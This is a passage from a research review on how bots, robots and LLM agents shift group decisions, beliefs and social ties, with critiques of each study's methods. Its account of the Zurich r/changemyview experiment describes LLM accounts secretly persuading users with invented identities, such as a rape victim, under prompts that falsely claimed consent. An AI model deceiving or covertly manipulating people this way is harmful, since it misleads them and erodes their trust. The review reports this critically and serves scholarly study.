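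It is also unclear whether the students were reacting to an AI or to a teammate who talked too much. The more an agent dominated a conversation, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52). With 16 groups, that correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.81. If it is real, a talkative person might do the same harm, and a quieter agent much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a small model, and old by late 2026, so the lack of new information in its messages may not be typical of current agents.

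The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group widened during the discussion, and described the social harm as immediate. But with only 33 groups, they could easily have missed a gradual change.

### Pooling scattered information

An agent might help a group more by drawing out what people know than by adding its own ideas. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups pool what their members know. Each member has part of the information, and the group can identify the best choice only by combining it. Groups often fail at these tasks because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

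Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave such a task to 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to pick one of three candidates for a university post. The researchers had rated every candidate on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The exceptional ratings were distributed like this:

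| Information available | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four shared attributes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What member 1 saw | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| What member 2 saw | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| What member 3 saw | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore started with a different favourite, and only member 1's was correct. Sharing only a little information could make things worse. For example, if member 3 mentioned only that C was exceptional for research coverage, member 1 would see A and C tied at three.

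A third of the groups worked without an assistant. In another third, an assistant running on GPT-5 posted messages to the whole group. In the rest, each member had an assistant whose messages only that member saw. Participants knew the assistants were AI. The assistants had no vote, so their role was closer to a chair's than an ordinary member's.

After each message from a participant, the model scored from 0 to 100 how useful each of three interventions would be: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing against a choice that the group was accepting too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, the assistant sent that kind of message. Its only information about the candidates' ratings came from what people wrote in the chat.

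All three members chose A in 15 of the 46 groups without an assistant (33 percent), 26 of the 46 with a shared assistant (57 percent), and 26 of the 46 with private assistants (57 percent). The difference between groups with and without an assistant was significant (P = 0.009).

### Information surfaced and choices made

Groups without an assistant revealed an average of 1.7 of the six privately held facts about candidate A. Groups with a shared assistant revealed 2.3, a significant increase, while groups with private assistants revealed 1.9, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Groups with private assistants repeated shared facts about half as often as groups without help, once the researchers adjusted for how much the groups had discussed.

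To separate information from choice, Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group could see by the end that A had the most exceptional ratings. They then counted how many of those groups chose A unanimously:

| Members who could see that A was best | No assistant | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
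| Two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |

At least two members could see the right answer in 23 groups with a shared assistant, compared with 18 groups without help and 13 with private assistants. Córdova and colleagues conclude that the shared assistant was best at bringing out information, while private assistants may have been better at helping groups act on the information they had.

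However, the extra information explains little of the improvement, even with a shared assistant. If the unassisted groups had been as well informed as the groups with a shared assistant, but had still chosen A only as often as they did at each level of information, their success rate would have risen from 33 to about 36 percent. If they had kept their own information but used it as successfully as the groups with a shared assistant, the rate would have been about 55 percent. This calculation is rough because some of the cells contain only a few groups, but it suggests that both kinds of assistant mainly helped groups reach a choice.

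The assistants made unanimous votes much more common but not much more likely to be correct. A group counted as right only if it voted unanimously for A, the correct candidate. The odds ratios in the paper imply that 23 groups without help voted unanimously for some candidate, compared with 37 with private assistants and 38 with a shared one. Among these unanimous groups, 65, 70 and 68 percent chose A, respectively. Unanimous votes for a wrong candidate rose slightly, from 8 groups to 11 with private assistants and 12 with a shared one.

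The summaries may explain much of this effect. The researchers' instructions included a sample summary that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, and that count determined the right answer. The assistant did not have the right answer, but it did some of the counting for the group. Few real hiring decisions depend on such a simple count.

The shared assistant's instructions listed which attributes each member held privately, though not the ratings, so it could prompt each member about those attributes. A private assistant had this information only about its own user, and a real shared assistant might lack it. The greater disclosure with the shared assistant may therefore have come partly from this information, and not just from speaking to everyone.

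Participants preferred the shared assistant on seven of eight measures, especially the feeling of collaborating with it. Some people with private assistants disliked that members received different messages.

### Relations and results

Participants in the hiring experiment rated how well their discussion flowed, how well members pooled information and how much they respected each other. None of these ratings differed detectably between groups with and without an assistant, even though the assistants substantially changed the decisions. People in groups with an assistant did send about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement with a choice. An agent can thus improve a group's decisions without people noticing a change in how they work together.

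In the film-plot task, by contrast, a contrarian agent made people feel less safe, but their later work stayed about the same. This is weaker evidence that relations within a group can change without affecting its decision, because Yan and colleagues measured what people wrote alone afterwards and did not ask the group for a joint plot. The discussions were also short, and the members were strangers. In a team that meets every week, people who feel unsafe might eventually stop raising problems, which could make the team's decisions worse.

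Traeger and colleagues' robot changed how people talked, and Córdova and colleagues' AI assistants changed what people chose, even though participants in both experiments knew the agents were artificial. Neither experiment included a disguised version of the same agent, so they cannot show whether people would have responded more strongly if they had believed it was human.

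## Bots in online communities

Members of an online community can ignore a message, miss it or leave. They also have habits and rules that predate any experiment. An agent that changes a ten-minute chat between strangers may therefore make little difference in a forum. An agent that stays in a forum for months may also have effects that develop too slowly to appear in a laboratory session.

### The same award from a person or a bot

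Bots are common on Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. Some post the rules or help moderate, and others write haiku. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether Reddit users respond differently to the same small kindness when it comes from an apparent person or from an account openly identified as a bot.

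Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards to posts and comments in 12 large subreddits for advice and general knowledge. An award costs the giver about a dollar and appears as a badge below the post. The researchers chose contributions from fairly inexperienced users and avoided sensitive topics.

Each award came with a private message. One account greeted the recipient as a "Reddit stranger", while the other said it was a bot. The message then praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. These eight combinations and a control group that received nothing made nine conditions, with 263 to 275 contributions in each and 2,442 in all.

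The researchers expected awards that cited logic or chance to have more influence when they came from the bot, and awards that praised empathy or morals to have more influence when they came from the apparent human. They compared each user's posts in the 12 hours after the award with their posts in the week before. None of the eight kinds of award increased the number or total length of people's contributions relative to the control group. People who won the bot's lottery posted less often (P = 0.027), wrote fewer words (P = 0.009) and used a less positive tone (P = 0.037).

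Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust these P values for the number of tests, but dropped the adjustment after finding mostly null or negative effects. Adjusting for only the eight comparisons with the control group on total words raises the smallest value from 0.009 to 0.072. The researchers made 72 comparisons with the control group across nine outcomes, not counting private replies. If awards had no effect at all, about 3.6 of those would fall below 0.05 by chance, and the paper reports four. The lottery result is therefore weak evidence that a bot's award discourages people, but it is a reason to run another experiment.

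The fourth result is that people whom the apparent human had praised for their morals received more votes from other users on their later contributions than the control group did (P = 0.048). Oda and colleagues note that this effect disappears under a stricter test. They found no other sign that awards changed how much attention recipients' later posts attracted. Other users could see the badge but not who had given it or why, so the bot's identity could influence them only through the recipient.

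Users were significantly more likely to reply privately to the account that appeared human than to the one labelled as a bot, usually to say thank you. They replied to the apparent human less often when it mentioned a lottery than when it praised their logic (P = 0.003), so at least some people had read the message. Labelling an account as a bot seems to have discouraged conversation, even though it made no reliable difference to how much people posted.

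Among people who replied to the account that appeared human, those praised for their morals posted more than the control group (P = 0.042). But this difference may only reflect how active the users were, because everyone who replied had come back to Reddit and felt like writing, while the control group included people who had logged off.

An earlier Reddit experiment found that awards did increase activity. It used anonymous awards and groups about three times as large, and it ran before Reddit replaced its award system with a more commercial one. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

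### A bot among the people one follows

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested a bot that made an argument, which gave people more to respond to than a badge or a one-line message. People could decide whether to keep hearing from it. The researchers recruited 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 US presidential election and ran sessions of 10 to 28 people on a platform that worked like a small social network.

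Each session had three rounds on one topic, such as immigration or inflation. In each round, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they believed a statement and explained why. They then saw three other entries and could change their rating. All three came from other participants in the control group, while one came from a bot in the treatment group. Finally, participants saw six entries, including the bot's in the treatment group, and chose three authors to follow. Entries from those authors were more likely to appear in later rounds.

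Every participant in the treatment group had their own version of the bot, which ran on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told it whether the statement was true, so it always gave the correct rating. It supported that rating with material from more than 70,000 news articles. Another program predicted which sources and style each person would prefer, and the bot adapted to those predictions. Participants knew when they agreed to take part that they might meet a bot.

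People who saw the bot moved an average of 0.35 points towards the correct answer, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. The difference is about half a standard deviation.

The bot did not need to be very persuasive to produce the 0.25-point difference between the groups. Suppose a participant and all her peers start two points away from the correct answer. The average of three peers' entries is then two points away, but replacing one with the bot's correct entry brings the average to 1.33 points away. If she moves 38 percent of the way towards that average, her rating shifts by 0.25 points. The experiment had no bot without personalisation and no human member who was always right, so it shows that a reliably correct source helped, but not that the tailoring or the language model was the reason.

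### Whether the bot changed whom people followed

In the treatment group, 70.2 percent of people followed the bot at least once, and 54.4 percent of those followed it in all three rounds. Proma and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that people would follow the bot more often than chance. However, people were choosing three authors out of six, so a random choice would include the bot half the time. Someone choosing at random in all three rounds would have an 87.5 percent chance of following it at least once, which is higher than the observed 70.2 percent.

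On average, people in the treatment group followed the bot in between 49 and 60 percent of rounds. About 38 percent followed it in every round and about 30 percent never did, whereas random choice would have produced 12.5 percent in each case. The bot therefore seems to have divided people into regular followers and people who avoided it. Inertia may explain part of this pattern, because the platform kept earlier choices in place until someone changed them.

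Proma and colleagues also report that people with a bot went on to follow human peers whose beliefs were closer to the bot's, and so more accurate. They scored each followed author from 0 to 4 by distance from the correct answer. To keep the bot's perfect score from affecting the result, they removed the most accurate of the three authors each person followed and averaged the other two. The average distance was 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group.

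This method favours the treatment group. When someone follows three people, the calculation leaves out the best of them, but when someone follows the bot and two people, it leaves out only the bot. If peers' ratings were spread evenly over the five options and everyone chose at random, the expected score would be 2.6 in the first case and 2.0 in the second. Since people followed the bot about half the time, that alone would create a gap of roughly 0.3, compared with the reported 0.46. The real bias depends on how widely the ratings varied. A fairer test would compare all the human authors each group followed. Without that test, the evidence that the bot improved people's choice of whom to follow is much weaker than the evidence that it improved their beliefs.

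In the treatment group, 51 percent of people later said they had felt they were interacting with a bot, compared with 22 percent of the control group, who had not encountered one. The bot influenced beliefs even though many people suspected it was there. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot built to mislead could probably spread false beliefs in the same way.

### Bots and the ties between activists

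Bots' effects on a movement could take months to appear. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) looked for such effects in Twitter data from the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. They began with 92,078 accounts at the core of the conversation on 7 and 8 June, when the protests peaked, and recorded who had reposted whom. They then did the same for two days in early September. Software classified 55 percent of the June accounts as bots, based on their profiles and activity.

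For each of 3,291 people, the researchers measured how closely that person's human contacts were tied to one another. If someone has k contacts with e ties among them, the clustering coefficient is

C = 2e / (k(k − 1)).

Four contacts could have six ties among them. If three of these exist, C is 0.5, and if one of the three disappears, C falls to 0.33. The researchers also identified 642 tightly knit communities and measured what share of the possible ties between their human members existed. They then tested whether human ties weakened more where people had been in greater contact with bots in June:

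| Later change in human ties | Association with bot contact, no controls | With controls | Additional association among supporters of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering around individuals | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.22 (standard error 0.05) |
| Density of communities | −0.87 | −0.71 | −0.44 (standard error 0.31) |

The two rows use different scales, so the sizes of the two associations cannot be compared. For individuals, about six-sevenths of the association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for earlier clustering and account characteristics. The association for communities shrank much less.

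Li and colleagues write that the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement at both the community and individual levels. But the additional association for supporters is small relative to its standard error in the community analysis and could easily be chance. It is clear in the main analysis of individuals, but it shrinks to −0.04, with a standard error of 0.04, when the researchers count only September reposts about Black Lives Matter.

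An observational study like this cannot establish that bots caused the loss of ties, because nobody assigned them to communities at random. Bots may gather where attention is intense and brief, and such communities would lose ties fastest even without them. For example, a celebrity's post might draw thousands of people and many bots to the same hashtag. If the people repost each other for two days and then return to their usual interests, their community will dissolve whether or not bots were present.

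To narrow the possible explanations, the researchers adjusted for ties measured in May, before the protests, and for community size and the age and activity of people's accounts. For individuals, they counted only the bots connected to a person's contacts and left out those the person had chosen to interact with. Using stricter definitions of a bot reduced the association for communities from −0.71 to about −0.41. None of these steps accounts for how short-lived a community's interest was likely to be. A stronger study would use an event that removed bots from some communities but not others for unrelated reasons, such as a platform purge that reached them at different times.

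Li and colleagues also say the erosion had little to do with what the bots said, but their models include no measure of the bots' messages. And reposts are a limited measure of the ties between people, since two activists who stopped reposting each other by September may still have been meeting in person.

### Bots that help run a community

On GitHub, a site where programmers develop software together, some projects install bots that propose updates, check code and merge approved changes under their own account names. Shi and Gong (2026), in *When Bots Join the Team*, followed 2,991 projects from two years before each adopted its first regular bot to two years after. These bots were simple rule-based programs. The most common, Dependabot, keeps the software a project relies on up to date.

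Shi and Gong measured conflict by counting "cascades", in which contributors successively change lines of code that someone else has recently changed. In the year after bot adoption, the average number of cascades per active contributor per month fell from 0.64 to 0.23. An index of how much a project's human contributors stayed the same from month to month rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Both measures changed sharply in the month of adoption, when the cascade rate fell by about 18 percent.

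Every project in the sample adopted a bot, so the study has no comparison group. The timing makes some rival explanations less likely. Adoption dates were spread over ten years, so a single change to GitHub cannot explain all the changes in conflict, and a slowly maturing project would be unlikely to change so abruptly. But cascades had been rising in the months before adoption. If projects adopt bots when conflict is unusually bad, conflict would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Shi and Gong reply that conflict fell below its earlier level and stayed there, though they accept that this does not rule out the explanation.

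Another problem is that some projects appear to have been inactive before they adopted a bot. A cascade rate can be calculated only for a project with active human contributors. Shi and Gong could calculate it for 2,383 projects in the year before adoption and 2,868 in the year after, which implies that about 600 projects had no active contributors beforehand. Some of these were probably new or recently revived, so their contributor index would have started near zero and risen as soon as people began to work, with or without a bot. Comparing projects that adopted a bot with equally active ones that adopted it later would show how much of the change remains after accounting for this.

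Shi and Gong propose that predictable bots give people a stable partner to organise their work around. As evidence, they show that projects with more bot activity had less conflict, and that this association shrinks from −0.354 to −0.015 after accounting for how consistently people worked together and how much they specialised. This would be expected if bots reduced conflict by changing how people organise themselves, but also if well-organised projects used more bots. However, they also cite an earlier study in which code-review bots sped up decisions but reduced discussion between people.

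Wikipedia has long relied on bots, and researchers have disagreed about whether those bots conflict with one another. According to Shi and Gong, Tsvetkova and colleagues reported in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017) that bots designed to be helpful on Wikipedia came into conflict, while Geiger and Halfaker argued the same year that much of the apparent conflict was routine coordination. The dispute is about how to interpret one bot undoing another's edit. Suppose a bot points a link to an article's new title, and a year later the article moves back. If a second bot then restores the old link, it reverses the first bot's edit even though both bots have worked as intended.

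The same ambiguity affects the GitHub study. A programmer who rewrites a colleague's lines may be fighting over them or finishing a job the two had agreed to share. A fall in cascades could therefore mean that programmers fought less or that they collaborated less closely.

### The covert experiment on r/changemyview

GitHub projects choose their bots and can remove them, but the members of r/changemyview had no such choice. On this subreddit, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. It has 3.8 million members, according to The Washington Post (Ho, 2025). Its rules forbid undisclosed bots and AI-written comments.

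On 26 April 2025, the CMV Mod Team told members in *META* (2025) that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments in the community for months. The moderators had learned of the experiment in March, when the researchers wrote to them after it ended. The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rules but said that the subject's importance justified it, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. In their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they cited warnings that malicious actors could use language models to manipulate public opinion.

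*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how 34 accounts posted comments written by several language models between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were based only on the post. Others also drew on the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

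The accounts also used invented identities. According to the moderators, one posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions for guessing users' characteristics, which included the false statement that those users had given informed consent.

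The moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the arguments their ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without asking it again. They requested an apology and asked the university to prevent publication. The university replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that suppressing the project would be disproportionate because it offered important insights and carried minimal risk.

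The university later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university also said that it would investigate and that the researchers had decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said the company had not known about it, had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands.

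### What the Zurich comments can show

The best-known claim about the results, that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans, appears in the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The technology site The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. Nothing in the case suggests that people reliably recognised the accounts as artificial.

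The comparison with people is much less reliable. The system posted the best of 16 drafts, while a human commenter may post a first thought. People also choose which posts to answer, and may pick posts they care about over ones whose posters are open to persuasion. A fair test would have randomly assigned posts to human and AI commenters who were trying equally hard. A delta is also a public gesture, and the experiment could not show whether anyone still held the new view a week later. The researchers could not be sure that every account they answered belonged to a person.

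Invented identities make the result even harder to interpret. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, and had people check samples of the labels. The accounts claimed an identity of their own in 43 percent of the comments, appealed to personal experience in 65 percent, cited outside sources in three-quarters, and disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93 percent. Earlier studies found that most human arguments on the forum made no appeal to authority.

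The released comments do not show which model or condition produced each one, so outsiders cannot check whether personalisation helped, or whether a comment persuaded by its argument or by a false story about surviving abuse. If the stories were what persuaded readers, a person willing to lie might have done just as well, though one person could not easily keep up 34 such characters.

Reddit's ordinary enforcement caught many of the accounts without identifying them as a group. The moderators listed 13 of the 34 accounts as still active when they made their announcement, so Reddit had already removed about 21 for breaking its terms of service. Yet the company says it did not know that an experiment was under way, and the moderators found out only because the researchers told them.

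The experiment measured individual replies, so it cannot show whether the bots changed what the forum as a whole believed or how its members argued. Critics were more concerned about trust. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asks whether the community can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are talking to bots. This harm is plausible and could affect people who never encountered one of the bot accounts, but nobody appears to have measured it by comparing the forum before and after the announcement.

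Other researchers have studied similar questions without hiding the possibility of a bot. Proma and colleagues told participants that they might meet one, and still found that the bot changed beliefs. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) report that their bot had this effect even when people knew it was an AI. Neither study measured how well an undisclosed agent persuades people who have no reason to expect one. But the Zurich researchers could have approached that question with volunteers who had agreed to some deception, on a forum set up for the purpose, though the setting would have been less natural.

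## Which traits give an agent more influence than its numbers

If all 20 members of a group are equally influential, three bots among them have 15 percent of the influence. An agent has more influence than its numbers if it moves the group further than an ordinary member would in the same position. Few experiments test this directly. The 2019 zebrafish trials came close, because they ranked the robot's influence against that of the fish around it. Most experiments compare versions of an agent that differ in one trait. Such experiments can show that the trait matters, but not how the agent compares with a person or an animal in its place.

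### The cases side by side

| Case and year | Species | Agents' share of the group | Trait varied | Change in the outcome | Did members know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter choice, 2007 | Cockroaches | 4 of 16 | Presence of light-preferring robots | Light shelter in 61% of choices, 27% without robots | Does not apply |
| Replicas in a maze, 2008 | Sticklebacks | 1 of 9 or 2 of 10 | Number | No clear effect with one, reliable following with two | Does not apply |
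| Colouring puzzle, 2017 | People | 3 of 20 | Noise and position | Median time 103.1 s with central bots at 10% noise, 232.4 s without bots; no clear change with eight other kinds | No, except in an added experiment |
| Naming a face, 2018 | People | Up to 21%, or 25–31% | Number | 6% of the others used the new name on average, or 72–100% | No |
| Robot in a ring-shaped corridor, 2019 | Zebrafish | 1 of 6 | Responsiveness | Alternating robot best at starting reversals in 7 of 10 trials, following robot in 2 of 10 | Does not apply |
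| Voting game, 2019 | People | 6 of 24 | Side taken and position | Favoured party averaged 53% of votes; deadlock in every game with bots on both sides | Not reported |
| Cooperation game, 2020 | People | 16 of 32, with as many ties as three people | Power over ties | Final cooperation 79.4%, 36.4% without bots | No, except in an added condition |
| Railway game, 2020 | People | 1 of 4 | Content of comments | 254 s of talk with a vulnerable robot, 124 s with a neutral one | Yes |
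| Robot leading one fish, 2023 | Guppies | 1 of 2 | Responsiveness | Median following episode 53.4 s, 3.1 s with a fixed robot | Does not apply |
| Three-person chats, 2025 | People | 1 of 3 | Style | Contrarian agent lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations in the film task | No |
| Public goods game, 2026 | People | 1 of 4 | Strategy and label | No detectable change in contributions | About half saw an AI label |
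| Describing a tangram, 2026 | People | 3, 8, 12 or 18 of 24 | Number | Agreement about 0.75, 0.53, 0.59 or 0.725; 0.695 without agents | Knew a partner might be an AI |
| Awards on Reddit, 2026 | People | One account | Label and stated reason | No increase in posting | About half saw a bot label |

These effects cannot be ranked on one scale because they are measured in seconds, votes, tokens and similarity scores. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome, the usual remedy, would mislead here because the standard deviation is calculated across groups for finishing times but across people for safety ratings. Group averages usually vary less than individuals do, so the same change would look larger in a study that measured groups.

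Dividing a group's change by its number of agents doesn't reliably measure each agent's influence. In the naming game, groups with 21 percent confederates barely changed, while groups with 25 percent changed almost completely, so the influence of one extra confederate depends on how many there already are. Some outcomes, such as the agreement score in the tangram game, also include the agents' own behaviour. The colouring result probably looks larger than it is because it is the best-supported of nine comparisons.

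### Acceptance and responsiveness

Halloy and colleagues varied acceptance by removing a robot's cockroach odour, which made cockroaches leave it much sooner. But they did not use unscented mobile robots in the trials with unequal shelters, so their work only suggests that the robots needed acceptance to change the group's choice. A robot does not always need acceptance to influence a group, since the free-swimming robot of 2013 changed how closely zebrafish kept together even though they did not treat it as one of their own.

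With people, researchers can vary whether an agent is labelled as human or artificial. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game about whether to cooperate, and were told truthfully or falsely whether their partner was a bot. Bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were playing with a bot. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports no such effect of the label in a public goods game. Participants saw the AI more as a tool than a teammate, but still contributed as much as people in groups where the agent was labelled human.

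The two results are compatible, because someone who distrusts the bot can withhold cooperation from it alone in a pair, while withholding in a group of four with a common pot also hurts the two other people. Mutzner and colleagues add that an earlier study found less cooperation with machines when participants believed that all their partners were machines.

The guppy and zebrafish experiments varied how responsive the robot was, and they give fair evidence that a robot leads better if it adapts than if it never does. Bots that responded to people had less success. Neither the tit-for-tat bots of 2020 nor the 2026 bot that matched its group's average detectably affected cooperation.

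Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested responsiveness more directly by telling eight agents to imitate their partners. Agreement did not change significantly, but the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words fell from 0.60 to 0.34. An agent that adapts may keep a companion who would otherwise leave, but it also loses some influence over where the group goes.

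### Stubbornness in two games

Chen and colleagues also told eight agents to keep their own wording. Final agreement was 9.6 percent lower than with ordinary agents, and the ratio of influence on ideas to influence on words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. They interpret the rise as greater dominance over ideas, but the ratio would also rise if the agents' words spread less. In the naming game, equally stubborn confederates led whole groups to adopt a new name. These results suggest that persistence matters, but Centola and colleagues did not test this because they varied only the number of confederates and never compared stubborn ones with flexible ones.

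The confederates all repeated the same name, while each tangram agent kept using its own sentence. A simple model shows how much this difference can matter.

### The voter model with stubborn members

In the voter model, members hold one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one randomly chosen member copies the opinion of another randomly chosen member. *Does a Single Zealot Affect an Infinite Group of Voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) added a "zealot" who favoured one opinion. *Voting and Catalytic Processes with Inhomogeneities* (2004) extended the model to competing zealots. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studied groups in which any number of members never change their opinion.

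Suppose that a members are stubborn for A and b are stubborn for B, while x ordinary members currently hold A and y hold B. An ordinary member switches from B to A at a rate proportional to y(x + a), and from A to B at a rate proportional to x(y + b). Subtracting one from the other gives

ya − xb.

The xy terms cancel because ordinary members convert each other equally often in both directions. Only the stubborn members produce a lasting drift, and it stops when ya = xb. The long-run average share for A is therefore

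a / (a + b).

In a group of 24 with three members stubborn for A and one for B, the share of the 20 ordinary members who favor A averages 3/4, or 15 members. The average is also 3/4 in a group of 1,000, where the same four stubborn members make up 0.4 percent. Starting opinions don't affect this average, and group size affects only how long the group takes to reach it. If each member has one turn per round on average, the group of 24 closes about a sixth of the remaining gap in a round, and the group of 1,000 closes about 0.4 percent.

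When there are few stubborn members, A's share can swing far from its average. In the model's group of 24, all 20 ordinary members choose A about 13 percent of the time, and A's share of the whole group falls below half about 9 percent of the time. Mobilia and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters with 135 stubborn for A and 45 for B. The ratio was again three to one, but A's share stayed mostly within six percentage points of 75 percent.

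If only one side has stubborn members, even a single one eventually wins over the whole group. If both sides have them, the group can never fully agree. With eight on each side, support for either side is between about 38 and 62 percent roughly two-thirds of the time, whether the group has 1,000 members or a million.

Stubbornness can therefore produce or prevent agreement, depending on whether the stubborn members stick to the same choice. This probably explains much of why the naming and tangram results conflict. But tangram players had countless possible descriptions instead of two, and only one group met the stubborn agents.

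### Why copying has no critical mass

The voter model has no critical mass because people adopt an option in proportion to how often they encounter it. In Centola and colleagues' model, people follow the majority of their recent partners, so a name used by a fifth of the group is adopted far less than a fifth of the time.

Suppose a committed minority makes up 20 percent of a group, and nobody else uses the new name yet. If each of the others copies one random member per round, 20 percent of them use the name after one round, 36 percent after two, 49 percent after three and 59 percent after four. Under the majority rule, their share stalls below 2 percent.

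A critical mass depends on how ordinary members respond as well as on how stubborn the minority is. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes versions of the voter model in which members do not respond in proportion to how often they meet an opinion. In these versions, opinion tends to settle at one of two levels when there are few zealots, but only one level remains above a critical number of zealots.

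The majority rule predicted most of the choices people made in the naming game, so it is the better guide for that game. Where people sometimes adopt an opinion after meeting it once, a few persistent agents could have more influence than the 25 percent figure suggests.

### Which members see the agent

In the voter model, everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when some people see more of one side. The researchers recruited 2,520 people to play a game in groups of 24, each split into two parties of 12. For four minutes, players could change their voting intention while watching a poll of six other players. Each player earned 2 if their own party ended with more than 60 percent of the votes, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did.

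In the baseline games, every poll showed three players from each party. The researchers then changed only who saw whom. Each player still appeared in the same number of polls, so nobody had a larger audience than anyone else.

A party can gain from this without adding supporters. Suppose each party fills 72 of the 144 places in the 24 polls. If Yellow had four of the six places in each of 18 polls and none in the other six, it would appear to be winning in 18 of the 24 polls. Half of Purple's places would be in the polls of the six players who see only Purple. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

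Each player's score depends on Δ, the share of the poll that came from the player's own party. The score is Δ if that share is more than half and −(1 − Δ) if it is less than half. A party's advantage, called the influence gap, is its members' average score minus the other party's average.

| Arrangement | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Even polls | 48% (neither party favoured) | 55% |
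| Polls arranged to favour one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Polls arranged so that both parties mostly saw themselves | 51% (neither party favoured) | 15% |
| Bots placed evenly for both parties | 50% (neither party favoured) | 0% |

When the polls favoured one party, it received more votes (P = 0.003) and won more often than its opponent (P = 0.02). Those games had no bots, so they are good evidence that position alone can shift a vote.

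The evidence about bots is weaker. Six bots that always backed one party raised its average vote share to 53 percent (P = 0.002), but the party did not win significantly more often (P = 0.2). Seven of the 40 games did not end in deadlock, and the reported figures imply that the party won five of them.

Part of the increase may also come from the bots' own votes. Suppose that a tenth of the people in each party end up voting for the other side, whatever the bots do. The favoured party has six bots that always vote for it and only six people who might leave, so it receives 12.6 of the 24 votes, or 52.5 percent, which is nearly the whole effect. The researchers also ran no games with six one-sided bots in ordinary positions, so they cannot separate the effect of the bots' placement from the effect of their one-sidedness.

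When both parties had bots, every game ended in deadlock, as expected from the voter model. Each party may have a reason to add stubborn agents, but if both do, everyone earns nothing.

### Noise, position and ties

Of these cases, only the colouring experiment varied both noise and network position, and its all-human games also suggest that the two interact. Shirado and Christakis found that groups without bots solved the most puzzles when their three best-connected people made an intermediate number of moves that added clashes. This is only a correlation across 30 games, but it suggests that people in central positions can help in the same way as the bots.

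Noise had a different effect in the tangram game. When Chen and colleagues switched to a less consistent model, the agents lost influence and final agreement rose from 0.534 to 0.725. Random moves in any direction can free a stuck group, but an agent has to keep using a particular word to get the group to adopt it.

A central position is not always an advantage either. In the cooperation game, the single bot drifted to the edge of the network after changing who was connected to whom, and cooperation held up.

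Shirado and Christakis compared bots that only cooperated with bots that also had power over people's connections to each other. Only some of the bots with this power helped. An ordinary member of a workplace or forum usually cannot break up other people's connections, but a platform's recommendation system may be able to.

### Number and similarity

The naming game and the stickleback trials varied the number of agents, and the number mattered most around a threshold. Once there are enough agents, change can be fast. In one population in Bin Tareaf's study of language-model agents, six committed agents among 24 completely replaced an established convention in 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent.

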